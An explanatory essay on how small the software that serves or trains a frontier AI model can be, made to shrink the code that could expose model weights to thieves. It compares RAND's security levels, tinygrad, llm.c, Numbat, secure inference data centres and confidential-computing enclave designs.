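# How small the software for serving or training a frontier AI model can be

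## What has to be trusted when a model runs or trains

A frontier AI model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Companies run these models in data centres full of specialised chips, with many layers of software between a customer's question and the chip that computes the answer. A program of about a thousand lines can run a language model, but the software that serves or trains a frontier model has millions. How much of that difference is avoidable matters for security as well as engineering, because a flaw in any code that can reach the model may let an intruder copy it.

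### Weights, inference and training

A language model is a fixed formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which hold everything the model has learned. To use the model, a program splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (three English words make about four tokens), and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a series of layers. Most of the computation in a layer is multiplication by a matrix of weights, y = Wx, where x is the incoming list and y is the outgoing one. Other steps mix in information from earlier tokens. Finally, the model produces a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher score means that token is more likely to come next.

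A forward pass is one run of the formula from input tokens to scores. During inference, the program uses the scores to pick a token, adds it to the text and repeats the forward pass until the answer is complete. Serving is inference for many users at once.

Training produces the weights. The program runs a forward pass on text whose next token it already has, computes a number L (the loss) that measures how wrong the scores were, and works backwards through the layers to find how L changes with each weight w. This backward half is backpropagation, and its result is the gradient, ∂L/∂w. An optimiser then moves every weight a little way against its gradient, in the simplest case by

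w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

with η a small step size. Practical optimisers also keep running averages for each weight. A training run repeats the step over an enormous body of text, on thousands of chips, and now and then saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the optimiser's state from which work can resume after a failure. So inference only reads the weights, while training rewrites them at every step.

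The US research organisation RAND (2024) focused on protecting the weights because they concentrate the whole cost of a model in one file. It cited a reported cost of $78 million to train GPT-4, compared with less than half a cent per thousand tokens to run it. A thief with the weights needs only some chips and the model's architecture to run the model, and may be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

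### From the request to the chip

A request first reaches a gateway, which routes it, counts tokens, limits the rate of use and filters content. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a public draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), place this gateway in a separate access zone, though it can also run among the computing machines. Behind it the layers run downwards:

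1. The serving engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, gathers many users' requests into batches and schedules them onto the model. It also manages the KV cache, stored intermediate results for earlier tokens that save recomputing them.
2. The framework, such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, supplies ready-made parts (layers, optimisers) and turns a description of the model into operations on arrays.
3. Compiled kernels are small programs that run on the accelerator, the GPU, TPU or similar chip that does the arithmetic. One kernel might do nothing but multiply matrices. The operating system's kernel is an unrelated thing with the same name.
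4. The collective communication library, such as Nvidia's NCCL, links accelerators when one is not enough. A typical operation is all-reduce, after which every accelerator holds the sum of all accelerators' values. Between machines it often uses remote direct memory access (RDMA), by which a network card reads or writes another machine's memory without that machine's processor.
5. The driver and its toolkit (CUDA for Nvidia's chips, ROCm for AMD's) allocate memory on the accelerator and submit kernels to it.
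6. The operating system controls the machine's memory, files and devices.
7. Firmware is the software inside the devices themselves: accelerator, network card, storage controller, the UEFI code that starts the machine, and the baseboard management controller, a small separate processor through which administrators restart and update a server from afar.

Guo and Tomlinson count firmware among the most significant threats to an AI data centre because it runs below the operating system with high privileges and survives a reinstallation of that system. Storage systems and schedulers such as Slurm and Kubernetes, which assign jobs to machines, sit alongside the software stack. Training uses much the same stack, but a training loop, often built on libraries such as Megatron Core or DeepSpeed, replaces the serving engine, and the accelerators constantly exchange gradients.

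### The attacker

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by resources and skill and defines a security level (SL) for defending against each class. The benchmarks are lists of minimum measures, and the last column shows one that concerns software.

| Level | Whom the system should thwart | Independent security layers | A demand on software |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | none specified | Check a program's reputation before adopting it |
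| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate efforts | none specified | Follow a secure development standard |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | 2 | Keep code that touches the weights minimal, with as little outside code as possible |
| SL4 | Most standard operations of leading state-level groups | 4 | Let only audited, signed code decrypt the weights |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations of the most capable states | 8 | Accept software only from in-house teams or extremely reliable suppliers |

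RAND says systems at SL1 through SL4 "can likely thwart" their attackers, but that one "could plausibly" claim this for SL5. It judged SL5 out of reach in 2024, though a draft standard for it has since appeared. Its experts disagreed deeply about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

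States differ from other attackers in their stock of zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. RAND reports that one sells for between $10,000 and $2.5 million, so a rich criminal group can afford a few. A state can do more than buy them. RAND cites a Chinese law that requires people who find flaws to tell the state before the vendor. It also cites a 2017 study that found a median of five years between an exploit developer's discovery of a flaw and an outsider's. Monitoring software and a modest second line of defence may stop an attacker with 2 zero-days but fail against one with 50. Guo and Tomlinson write that AI now enables attackers to develop and deploy zero-day attacks quickly, so the supply has probably grown since.

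The many layers listed above give no protection against such an attacker, because one layer does not shield the weights from another. On an ordinary server, the framework, the communication library and the upper part of the driver normally share one process and one memory space, often with code from the serving engine. An attacker who runs hostile code in any of them can read everything the others can. The operating system's kernel can read that process's memory from outside, and an RDMA network card can read any memory the machine has opened to it.

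Several of these levels have had documented security flaws. RAND lists ShellTorch, which let attackers run code on TorchServe, a model server for PyTorch; a remote code execution flaw in Hugging Face's Transformers library; and LeftoverLocals, which let one program extract another's private data from a GPU's memory. RAND does not link any of them to a theft of frontier weights, but they make it hard to assume that any one layer is secure.

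A single flaw may be enough for a thief to reach the weights, but the thief still has to get them out. RAND gives the example of limiting a research server's output to 400 kilobytes an hour, at which rate a terabyte would take about 285 years. A public service cannot run at that rate, and a thief might settle for a smaller copy compressed to 4 bits per weight, so the limit helps most where few people need much output. More broadly, RAND recommends independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if every other layer has failed. Two libraries in the same process are not independent in this sense, even if they do different jobs.

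Shrinking the software also addresses only some of the threats to a model's weights. RAND's catalogue lists 38 routes to the weights, including bribery and armed break-ins, and even a tiny code base does not protect against a bribed engineer.

### Three groups of code

The trusted code base of a model is all the code whose failure or subversion could expose or alter the model's weights. The term adapts NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)*, which covers all the protection mechanisms, in hardware, firmware and software, that together enforce a security policy. The trusted code base excludes hardware, which has no line count in the ordinary sense, and includes code that enforces no policy but has access to the weights, such as a matrix multiplication. *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security* states, "A trusted system must be trusted for something", and here the code is trusted to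 keep the weights secret and unaltered. Code is therefore not included merely because it can crash the service.

Group A is code that can access unencrypted weights when it runs, whatever its purpose. A logging library that never touches the weights still belongs to group A if it runs in the process that holds them.

Group B is code that determines what group A runs, such as compilers, loaders and deployment tools. A compromised installer can put hostile code where the weights are, even if it never handles the weights itself. In a similar case in December 2022, attackers replaced torchtriton, a package that PyTorch's prerelease builds depended on, with a malicious one that extracted sensitive data from the machines that installed it.

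Group C is code that handles only ciphertext or text. It includes a gateway on its own machine, and a storage server that holds encrypted checkpoints, provided the encryption includes a check for tampering. An attacker who takes over group C is well placed to send malformed requests, but still needs a flaw in group A or B to reach the weights.

Only groups A and B count as the trusted code base. Code that fits both groups counts once, in A. Line counts are of source lines, excluding tests, for a stated version and date. Group B has no natural stopping point, because a compiler is built by another compiler and runs on an operating system. Any figure for B is therefore a minimum.

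Under this rule, group A on an ordinary server includes everything from the serving engine down to the operating system, along with the firmware of the accelerator and the network card. Schedulers belong to at least group B, as does the management controller, which can change boot settings and install firmware.

### A program that answers one prompt

A single file of C code with, say, a thousand lines can run a small model on a laptop's processor. It loads the weights from disk, splits the prompt into tokens, repeats the forward pass and prints each new token.

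Those lines are in group A, along with the C and mathematics libraries, which run in the same process, and the operating system, which reads the weights from the disk and may keep a copy in its file cache. The disk's firmware is also in group A if the weights file is unencrypted. Group B includes the compiler, the linker, and the package manager, which can replace the libraries. On a typical laptop, the terminal window is in group A because, although it only displays text, it runs under the same user account and could open the weights file.

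If the terminal moves to a second machine that exchanges only text with the first, it joins group C without any change to its code. Encrypting the file moves the disk's firmware to C too, but adds some decryption code to A. Confidential computing is a larger step, in which hardware isolates running code and data from the machine's owner and operating system and gives signed proof of what is running. Under RAND's conditions, the key must never leave the isolated environment, and only audited, signed code may run there, returning only the model's response. If the isolation holds, most of the laptop's operating system moves to group C, while the code that checks the signatures joins B. This removes most of an operating system from the trusted code base with little change to the thousand lines of model code.

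### What a line count can show

Counting the trusted code gives a rough idea of how much people would have to read. This matters at SL4, where RAND wants the remaining critical surface to be small enough for comprehensive and often manual review. The count also shows a drawback of general-purpose software. *Minimizing the TCB* points out that such software contains functions a given application never needs, which still enlarge that application's trusted base.

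A line count is only a rough proxy for complexity. *Practical Principles for Computer Security* (Lampson, 2006) advised keeping the trusted base "small and simple" and validating each component, and a line count measures only size. A hundred lines that parse requests from strangers can be more dangerous than ten thousand that multiply matrices of fixed size. Closed firmware has no public source to count, and a short program that calls a large library depends on the library's code too. Whether fewer lines mean fewer exploitable flaws is a separate, empirical question.

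### Where the positions part

People disagree about how far this code can shrink. Some think a small stack can both serve and train a frontier model. Others think only inference can realistically be hardened. A third group thinks training must be protected too, however difficult that is.

The disagreement is partly about how small each layer can be. RAND expected popular machine-learning platforms to fail a strict review because they have many dependencies. It also expected that either securing them or building an alternative in-house would take very significant effort, but it did not estimate how large the alternative would be.

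Another part of the disagreement is over which layers can move to group C. Moving them is harder for a frontier model than in the laptop example, because a frontier model runs on accelerators, and in mid-2024 RAND described confidential computing on GPUs as nascent, not ready for production and unprotected against physical attack.

Training is harder than serving to confine to a narrow interface. For serving, RAND proposes an interface that accepts text and returns tokens or their scores. For fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, it proposes two calls, one that takes input vectors and returns the final layer's results, and one that takes gradients for the final layer and returns gradients for the inputs. Both interfaces keep the weights behind a fixed boundary, but researchers often want more access than this. An engineer who can run the model with any loss function and read the loss can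 extract the weights, and popular debugging and interpretability software needs full access to them. At SL5, RAND therefore expects training to take place on a completely isolated network, with at most 50 gigabytes leaving it per month, while a production model could run inside a specialised device that never releases its weights. This plan protects training mainly through network isolation and leaves open whether the training code could be small.

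## The case that a small stack can train as well as serve

The most optimistic position is that a single code base, short enough for a few people to read in full, could both train and serve a frontier model. A lab could then audit one program and use it for both tasks. So far the case rests on the mathematics of training and on a few small stacks that work at a much smaller scale.

### How little training adds to the arithmetic

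If the columns of X are a batch of inputs, the matrix multiplication in a layer becomes Y = WX. When the backward pass reaches that layer, it already has ∂L/∂Y, the effect of each output on the loss, and it needs two more products:

∂L/∂W = ∂L/∂Y · Xᵀ

∂L/∂X = Wᵀ · ∂L/∂Y

(The ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns.) The first product is the gradient for the layer's own weights, and the second is the gradient passed to the layer below. So a program that can multiply matrices can do most of the arithmetic of training. The other operations in a layer each need a short gradient rule, and the optimiser is a few lines of code that run for every weight.

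Andrej Karpathy's *llm.c* can train GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on an ordinary processor. It had just over 1,000 lines of C when it was released in April 2024 (Willison, 2024). One file holds the forward and backward code for every layer, and a test checks that ten training steps give the same losses as PyTorch. In Karpathy's example, a laptop starts from the released weights of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million, and trains for 40 steps on Shakespeare, reducing the loss on unseen text from 5.25 to 4.11. The program is complete, but each step handles only 256 tokens and takes about 1.3 seconds, which is far too slow for serious training.

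An early GPU version had about 3,000 lines, including its own kernels. By June 2024 it ran about 7% faster than PyTorch's latest test build and could reproduce the smallest GPT-2 from scratch. Much of that speed came from Nvidia's libraries. cuBLAS multiplied the matrices, cuDNN could supply the attention step (which mixes in information from earlier tokens), and NCCL connected several GPUs. In Karpathy's source file, cuBLAS is only "a single line of interpretable code", as he says in its defense, but the whole closed library runs in the process that holds the weights, so all of it belongs to group A. The 1,000-line program is therefore better evidence that training code can be short, because the fast version is short partly because it relies on Nvidia's code.

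### Code that works around other code

George Hotz, who leads the small company behind the tinygrad framework, argues that almost all the code in a large stack is avoidable. In *Five years of tinygrad* (December 2025), he writes that every code base contains workarounds for problems in other code, and he guesses that such workarounds make up 98% of all software. His example is a language-model server. Its users need fast computation on GPUs and a standard way to send requests, yet the usual servers and their dependencies contain millions of lines of code. Hotz attributes this to programmers writing each piece to fit the other pieces. Someone who starts from the hardware and the goal can leave out most of that code.

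The 98% is an impression, not a measurement, and some workarounds deal with faults in the chips, so a rewrite would still need them. Still, tinygrad's size gives the argument some support. It had 14,556 lines in July 2025 and 18,935, excluding tests, in December 2025. Hotz put Google's JAX framework at 400,000 lines, the compiler toolkit MLIR at 950,000 and PyTorch at 3.3 million. He got these estimates from ChatGPT and does not say whether they include tests, so the exact ratios are unreliable. But even if the PyTorch estimate were five times too high, PyTorch would still have been about 45 times as large as tinygrad was in July 2025.

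Hotz rejects the objection that tinygrad is small only because it does less. He wrote in July that it already matched its rivals' features, and in December that it outperformed PyTorch on many workloads, though he gave no benchmarks. However, the project's history shows that adding features has taken more code. tinygrad's *Releases* lists version 0.6.0 at 2,516 lines, and the notes for tinygrad 0.7.0 list that version at 4,311. By December 2025, the code was more than seven times as long as in 0.6.0. Hotz expects the finished stack to have about 20,000 lines. Even if the code doubled three more times from its December 2025 size, it would have about 150,000 lines, less than half his figure for JAX.

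### How tinygrad works

When a program asks tinygrad to multiply two arrays and add up the result, tinygrad first records the operations in a graph without running them. Once the program needs the answer, tinygrad divides the graph into kernels, generates code for each one and sends it to the accelerator. A guide on skills.sh lists the stages as the user's arrays, the graph of operations, the schedule of kernels, the generated code and the runtime for the device.

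The graph uses few kinds of operation. An early description listed four: operations on each element of one array (such as a logarithm), operations on matching elements of two arrays (such as addition), reductions (such as a sum) and movements (such as a change of shape). Matrix multiplication is not among them, but a program can build it from them. Each entry of C = AB is

C_ij = Σ_k A_ik · B_kj

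so it is enough to stretch A and B into a common three-dimensional shape, multiply them element by element and sum over k. If each dimension were 4,096, doing this literally would mean storing 69 billion intermediate numbers. Because tinygrad waits until it has the whole graph, it can generate one kernel that multiplies and adds as it goes. The early code did not fully live up to the description. In an exchange between orlp and georgehotz, orlp pointed out that convolution, a common operation in image models, had its own separate implementation, and Hotz replied that only older backends used it.

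This design supports the claim that a small stack can train a model as well as serve it, because each primitive operation needs one gradient rule and the generator that produces the forward kernels can also produce the backward ones.

Making the kernels fast is harder. A person or a program must decide which data sits in which memory and when each calculation runs. Hotz argues that this is the same problem at every scale, from the registers inside one core to a cluster of machines, and that existing stacks waste code by using a different library to solve it at each scale. He wants to formulate the problem once and search automatically for the fastest schedule. He bases this on the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods with more computing power tend to beat hand-crafted ones. He calls the plan "a big if". *A Principled ML Compiler Stack in 5,000 Lines of Python* (Trifonov,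 2026) describes a smaller project that also set out to build a language-model compiler without outside libraries.

According to Hotz, neural networks suit this kind of search because their execution does not depend on the data. That is less true of many recent models. In DeepSeek-V3, for example, a router sends each token to a few specialised sub-networks, so only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion weights are active at once (MLCommons, 2026). The choice of sub-networks depends on the text, and NVIDIA reports that the resulting network traffic comes in bursts. A program can force a fixed schedule by reserving equal room for every sub-network, but it then wastes capacity or drops some tokens. The search may still work well inside one chip, where most of the arithmetic happens, but there is little evidence that a single method works at every scale.

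### What the line count leaves out

In July 2025 Hotz wrote that tinygrad contained all the code needed to drive an AMD RDNA3 GPU except LLVM, a large compiler toolkit that turns generated code into machine instructions. In December his team was only beginning to remove LLVM. The finished stack would still need Python, the GPU's firmware and, on an ordinary machine, an operating system. Hotz's count excludes the firmware and the operating system.

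Because tinygrad compiles kernels while the program runs, any compiler library it loads alongside the weights moves from group B to group A. Removing LLVM would therefore matter more for tinygrad than for a stack that compiles everything beforehand on another machine.

The count is also more complete for some hardware than for other hardware. tinygrad's *Runtimes* lists backends that rely on Nvidia's CUDA or Apple's Metal. Phoronix's *Tinygrad 0.12 Released With Mesa NIR/NAK Support* reports that on Nvidia chips, version 0.12 can instead use a compiler from Mesa, an open-source graphics project. Auditors can read Mesa's code, but they would have to count it along with tinygrad's. The same release extended tinygrad's own AMD driver to the MI300 and MI350 data-centre chips.

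That driver is one of tinygrad's more unusual parts. Normally a program hands its work to AMD's ROCm libraries, which pass it to AMD's driver in the operating system's kernel. tinygrad can skip the libraries, prepare the commands itself and put them in a queue that the GPU reads. Its AM backend also bypasses AMD's driver and controls the GPU directly over the PCI bus. Tom's Hardware's *AMD VP uses AI to create Radeon Linux userland driver in Python* notes that this breaks features such as multitasking and virtual GPU memory. Losing multitasking might not matter on a machine that runs one model for one owner, but programs that share a machine would lose some of the separation between them.

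In 2024 AMD's Felix Kuehling, the long-time architect of that driver's compute part, looked at an early version of tinygrad's code. One backend used AMD's runtime library, and a newer one bypassed it. Kuehling was intrigued by the use of Python for such low-level work, but he saw "many problems" with the newer backend, which he thought was probably unrelated to the most urgent bugs at the time. His comments are weak evidence about tinygrad's present driver, because they came from a first look at code that has since changed. The more lasting concern is that AMD's engineers know many things about the hardware that an outsider has to discover by trial and error.

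AMD has since borrowed the idea for its own tests. In March 2026 Anush Elangovan, a vice president at the company, published a small Python driver inspired by tinygrad's. An AI wrote all the code. Tom's Hardware stressed that the driver in the operating system's kernel still did almost all the heavy work. The upper part of a GPU driver can evidently be short, but Elangovan's version still relies on the larger part in the kernel.

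### An independent stack over a full training run

None of this shows that a rewritten stack can match an established one over a long training run. Tran and Dang (2026), in *Numbat*, tested whether one can, using a framework in the Zig programming language that covers everything from image decoding to multi-GPU training. They trained a model with 25.9 million weights to detect objects in photographs, starting from random weights. Training for 500 passes over 118,287 images took 9.6 days on three consumer GPUs.

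The detector scored 0.4956 on a standard accuracy measure, compared with a published 0.502 for the reference software. Tran and Dang released the weights and scored them with the reference software's own tool, so outsiders can check the result without Numbat. They did only one full run, so it is hard to tell whether the small gap in accuracy is due to chance. On one GPU, Numbat was about as fast as the PyTorch-based reference. On three, it reached about 108 images a second, compared with the reference's 154, and used nearly twice as much memory.

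Numbat is better evidence that a stack can be independent than that it can be small. It has more than a hundred models and over 1,400 functions that other programs can call, and Tran and Dang publish neither its source nor a line count. On Nvidia GPUs it also relies on cuBLAS, Nvidia's run-time compiler and, for some operations, cuDNN, and it can optionally use NCCL. A newer backend compiles its kernels with the Zig compiler and needs only a display driver, but the detector run used Nvidia's software.

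### Errors that do not crash

An attempt before the successful run stalled at about a fifth of the target score for 43 passes over the data. Nothing crashed, and the loss kept falling. Tran and Dang eventually found ten silent differences between their training code and the reference.

Several of these errors made each other worse. Numbat drew some initial weights from a range 2.45 times too wide, which made gradients too large for 16-bit numbers. A rescaling step also ran in 16 bits when it should have used 32. Training in 16 bits normally multiplies the loss by a large factor to keep small gradients from vanishing, and lowers the factor when a number overflows. With three GPUs reporting overflows, Numbat kept lowering the factor until the model stopped learning. The same code in 32 bits recovered within seven steps, so a test at higher precision would have missed the problem. Separately,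 all three GPUs applied the same random changes to their training images, which cut the variety of the data to a third.

None of these errors would have exposed the weights, but each could have ruined an expensive run. Tran and Dang caught them by comparing Numbat with the reference at five levels, from single operations up to the final score. An automatic check could also stop a run if it fell more than 20% below the reference's curve. Karpathy's tests against PyTorch follow the same principle on a smaller scale. So people who build a small stack may still need a large one to check it against. The large one can stay out of the trusted code base, because it can train a public model on separate machines. This works less well for a new frontier architecture, because no finished reference run exists for it.

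AI may make such rewrites take much less work. Anthropic told investors that its model wrote or ported almost all the kernels for a new AMD chip in about three days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs*. Anthropic said the work used to take six to 12 months. If that holds up, a lab could write only the kernels its own model needs and skip the general-purpose libraries. But the claim covers only prompt processing for one model, and the kernels still have to be checked. When AMD's researchers tested a kernel-writing agent on 30 expert-written kernels in August 2025, it got 19 right.

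### The distance to a frontier run

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, about 3,300 times as many as the smallest GPT-2 and 15,600 times as many as Numbat's detector. At that size the software has to work differently, because training no longer fits in one GPU's memory. A common training setup needs about 16 bytes per weight: two for the weight, two for its gradient, four for a more precise copy and eight for the optimiser's running averages. For the smallest GPT-2 that is about 2 gigabytes, which fits on one GPU. For Llama 405B it is about 6.5 terabytes, which would need 23 GPUs with 288 gigabytes of memory each, before counting intermediate results.

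Numbat keeps a full copy of its model on every GPU, but a frontier model is too large to fit on one. The training program has to split the model across GPUs and pass results between them at every step. *Llm.🔥*, a GPT-2 trainer written in Mojo, uses an existing package for this kind of communication, which its developer calls "the other half of a real training framework."

Large runs currently depend on large stacks. In MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026), the cloud company CoreWeave describes training Llama 405B to the benchmark's target quality in 9.77 minutes on 4,096 GPUs. CoreWeave used Nvidia's NeMo framework and split the work in three ways. Even this test is short compared with a full training run. By November 2026 the largest entry used 10,240 Nvidia GPUs, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*, while the largest with AMD chips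 used 128. But a first attempt at a small stack would not need thousands of GPUs, since Hewlett Packard Enterprise ran the 405B benchmark on a single rack.

Hotz's company, tiny corp, makes a more ambitious claim about serving. TechRadar's *Tiny's new AI workstation is anything but* describes a $30,000 machine on which tinygrad lets four GPUs read weights directly from solid-state drives. The company says it can run Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion weights, at 40 tokens a second. Nobody outside the company has tested this. TechRadar calculates that the drives alone could supply only about four tokens a second. To reach 40, the GPUs would have to hold nearly all the weights that each token uses, although they have room for only about 8% of the model.

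The clearest test of training was a contract with AMD. In July 2025 Hotz said that tiny corp had a year to train Llama 405B on AMD hardware as fast as Nvidia could. In December he described the goal as an MLPerf entry for the model on AMD's MI350X chip. MLCommons listed tinycorp among the 24 organisations that submitted results in June 2026, but AMD's statement on that round, which also covers its partners' results, mentions no 405B run. *Technical Dive into AMD's MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission* (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2026) describes AMD's own entries, which covered an 8-billion-weight model, fine-tuning of a 70-billion-weight one and an image generator. It is therefore unclear whether tiny corp completed the 405B run or matched Nvidia's speed.

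## The case for hardening inference alone

A more modest proposal is to protect the finished model where it runs, without building a secure training stack. Its supporters think existing technology can do this, because running a model is a much more constrained job than training one. A lab that takes this view can start before anyone knows whether a small stack can train a frontier model.

### Why inference is easier to constrain

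Because inference only reads the weights, a lab can encrypt them once, record their hash (a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the data changes) and then block any change to them. Unlike a training site, which has to save checkpoints, an inference site also doesn't need a way for weights to leave the machines' memory.

Serving one model takes the same few operations for every token, so engineers can remove the code for gradients, other architectures and other chips, and leave the rest unchanged for months. An audit or a mathematical proof covers only one version of a program, so it stays useful longer for inference code than for training code, which researchers change constantly.

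Users need only text, so the gateway can stay in group C. A text-only interface also slows down a thief. If a site produces 10,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, an intruder who replaced every answer with stolen data would need about 290 days to extract a terabyte. At a million tokens a second, it would take less than three days, so small sites benefit far more than large ones.

The case for stripping the software down is that ordinary stacks are expected to be vulnerable to capable attackers. RAND estimated that the most capable states have a better than 80% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning stack, compared with less than 20% for an amateur. These figures are rough averages of expert opinion. Sella Nevo writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that leading AI labs can have code bases of up to billions of lines. His source is an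 article about Google's company-wide repository, most of which presumably has nothing to do with AI models, but even a small part of it would be too much to review by hand.

Commercial services only partly fit this description, because labs frequently release new models and faster serving methods, and customers want to upload files and let the model use the web. A site that keeps its program fixed and its interface narrow has to give up some of these updates and features.

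### RAND's secure inference data centres

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 sites to protect trained models from the most advanced state attackers. The design combines strict partitioning, one-way data diodes and formally verified protocols between the partitions.

On an ordinary server, the layers share one memory space, so a flaw in the code that parses strangers' requests can give an attacker direct access to the weights. Partitioning removes that direct access by running the parser in a separate partition from the weights.

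A data diode is a hardware link that carries data in only one direction. It can be as simple as an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other. An attacker who takes over all the software on both sides still cannot reverse the flow. Inference needs traffic both ways, so a site could use one diode for prompts and another for answers. Malicious code could still disguise pieces of the weights as answers, so the outgoing side needs a rate limit or a check on what passes. A diode also returns no acknowledgement to the sender, which rules out most ordinary network protocols.

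Formal verification means writing down exactly what a system may do and then proving mathematically that it never does anything else. For a protocol between two partitions, the property to prove might be that no sequence of messages can make the inner partition release anything except a finished response. RAND recommends formal methods for high-assurance components, and verifying those is a much smaller task than proving a whole serving engine correct. A bug in a matrix multiplication could still produce wrong answers, but the partition around it should keep the weights from leaking. The proof holds only under its assumptions, so a proof that assumes the hardware works as specified gives no protection against a chip that someone has tampered with.

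RAND applies the same approach from the overall concept down to the circuits, and wants each part to have only the features its purpose requires. It acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make these sites unsuitable for general use, and recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot deployments. The restrictions are hard to relax because much of the sites' security depends on them. For example, a lab that wanted to add a faster serving method would have to repeat at least part of the review.

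RAND's boldest claim, made in 2026, is that such sites "can be implemented today using proven technologies". In 2024, when it judged SL5 out of reach, RAND wrote that running production models at that level needed more research and development. It suggested building devices like hardware security modules, which use secret keys without releasing them, but with an interface designed for machine learning. The two statements are compatible, because in 2024 RAND had already tried to leave out measures that would need novel research. But in 2026 it also recommends that stakeholders begin detailed design and prototyping. So the claim is that the necessary parts exist, and a working site is still needed to show that they withstand attack when combined.

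Nevo, who co-wrote the 2024 report, also wants to start with inference. He proposes that the US government fund small pilot sites that support inference but not pretraining, the long first stage of training. The pilots would test the technology, train staff and run sensitive government work. They could also provide emergency protection for models whose need for it becomes clear only after training. Full-scale SL5 sites would come later and cost tens of billions of dollars. His proposal does not support the stronger view that training cannot be protected.

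### Confidential inference, step by step

RAND's plan needs a new building, while *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, describes how to use confidential computing to protect a model on a cloud company's machines. Pattern Labs is a security company now called Irregular. Its chief executive is another co-author of RAND's 2024 report, so these proposals come from a fairly small group of people.

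The design assumes that the attacker controls everything outside a hardware-isolated environment, called an enclave. This includes the host's operating system, the network and the storage. The weights still have to be decrypted somewhere, because methods for computing on encrypted data are not yet practical for models of this size. The design confines the decrypted weights to the enclave:

1. Engineers build the enclave program and record its hash. The model's owner and the cloud company both audit the source code. If the build is reproducible, each can compile the program separately and check that the results match.
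2. The owner encrypts the weights and the architecture with a data key and puts them in ordinary storage. A key server holds a second key, which encrypts the data key.
3. A program on the host starts the enclave, and a security chip measures each piece of software as it loads.
4. The enclave generates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs an attestation document that contains the measurements and the public key.
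5. The key server checks the signature and compares the measurements with an approved list. If they match, it encrypts the data key with the enclave's public key and sends it back, so that only the enclave can open it.
6. The enclave fetches the encrypted weights, decrypts them and loads them onto the accelerator.
7. Prompts enter the enclave, the model runs and answers leave. The weights stay inside. If the users' text must also be secret from the cloud company, prompts and answers are ciphertext everywhere else.

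The measurement is a running value m, which the chip updates for each piece of code:

m ← H(m ‖ H(code))

Here H is a hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. A change to any piece, or to the order in which the pieces load, gives a different final m. An attacker who adds one line to the enclave program therefore fails the key server's check. The host carries the encrypted weights and the encrypted key and can refuse to pass them on, but it cannot read them.

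The key server then becomes an obvious target. If it is an ordinary cloud service, an attacker who takes over the owner's administrator account can edit the access policy and decrypt the weights without touching the enclave. The owner can run the key server on its own machine instead, but then has to secure the connection and write the attestation check correctly. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that under RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5, the key server effectively has to be inside the enclave. That is difficult with some current enclaves because they have no permanent storage for a key.

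### What stays inside the boundary

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a version that the company was building in June 2025. One server turns the customer's text into tokens and never receives the weights. A second server runs the model. Most of its software also stays outside the boundary, where engineers can change it often. A small loader runs inside the boundary, on its own virtual machine. It decrypts data, sends it to the accelerator, starts the computation and returns encrypted results.

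The loader looks like a "virtual accelerator" to the software outside it. It accepts only programs signed by a secure build server, which signs code after several engineers have reviewed it. Anthropic argues that if the loader runs correctly, the weights and the users' data remain confidential whatever the rest of the system does.

This would take a large part of the serving engine out of group A. Code that handles only encrypted data and sends requests to the loader would move to group C. The loader belongs to group A, and so do the signed programs, because they run on the accelerator alongside the decrypted weights. The build server and the key server, which decides which enclave may have the weights, are in group B. The design shows where to draw the boundary, but Anthropic gives no line counts for these parts, so we can't tell from it how small the code inside the boundary could be.

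Anthropic's version also had a gap, because the features needed to share encrypted memory between a host and an accelerator were not well established at the time. The company therefore planned to rely on its cloud providers for physical security and for the hypervisor, the software that separates virtual machines on one computer. A hypervisor that can read the loader's memory is still in group A. Anthropic described the work as early and said it was too soon to forecast specific designs.

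Even a perfect boundary does not make the code inside it safe. NVIDIA says that attestation in its own confidential containers verifies which software is running but does not prevent flaws in the application. The easiest way to build an enclave is to treat an entire virtual machine as one, but the enclave then includes a whole operating system. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a flaw in the Linux kernel, Docker, PyTorch or TensorFlow endangers any enclave that includes that software. They advise starting from an empty image and adding only the libraries the program needs.

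The enclave also has to connect to the key server and set up encrypted connections, so it contains code that parses replies from outside. A hostile host can forge or alter some of those replies, and a bug in a parser could let the attacker run code inside the enclave, with the weights, after it has passed attestation.

Fixed software creates a related problem when someone finds a flaw in it. The owner can release a corrected enclave, but the old version still has genuine measurements. An attacker can start the old version, let it obtain the key and then exploit the flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "bring your own vulnerable enclave" attack. The defence is to remove old versions from the approved list promptly, so the owner needs a secure way to replace even software that is meant to stay fixed.

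### Weights outside the enclave

The Pattern Labs and Anthropic design protects a model only during inference. The weights could still be stolen from an insecure backup or from the training site. The design also doesn't cover fine-tuning or interpretability research, although both use the weights.

A lab that trains outside an enclave has unencrypted weights before step 2 begins. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the lab could harden its training servers as well as possible and destroy the unencrypted copy once the encrypted one is ready. The weights would still be exposed throughout training, and the lab would have to decrypt them again to fine-tune them further. Training could instead take place entirely inside an enclave, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the design of such a system to others.

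The design also covers only a single accelerator, not the links between several. This is a serious omission for frontier models. At two bytes per weight, Llama 405B takes up 810 gigabytes, nearly three times the memory of a 288-gigabyte GPU.

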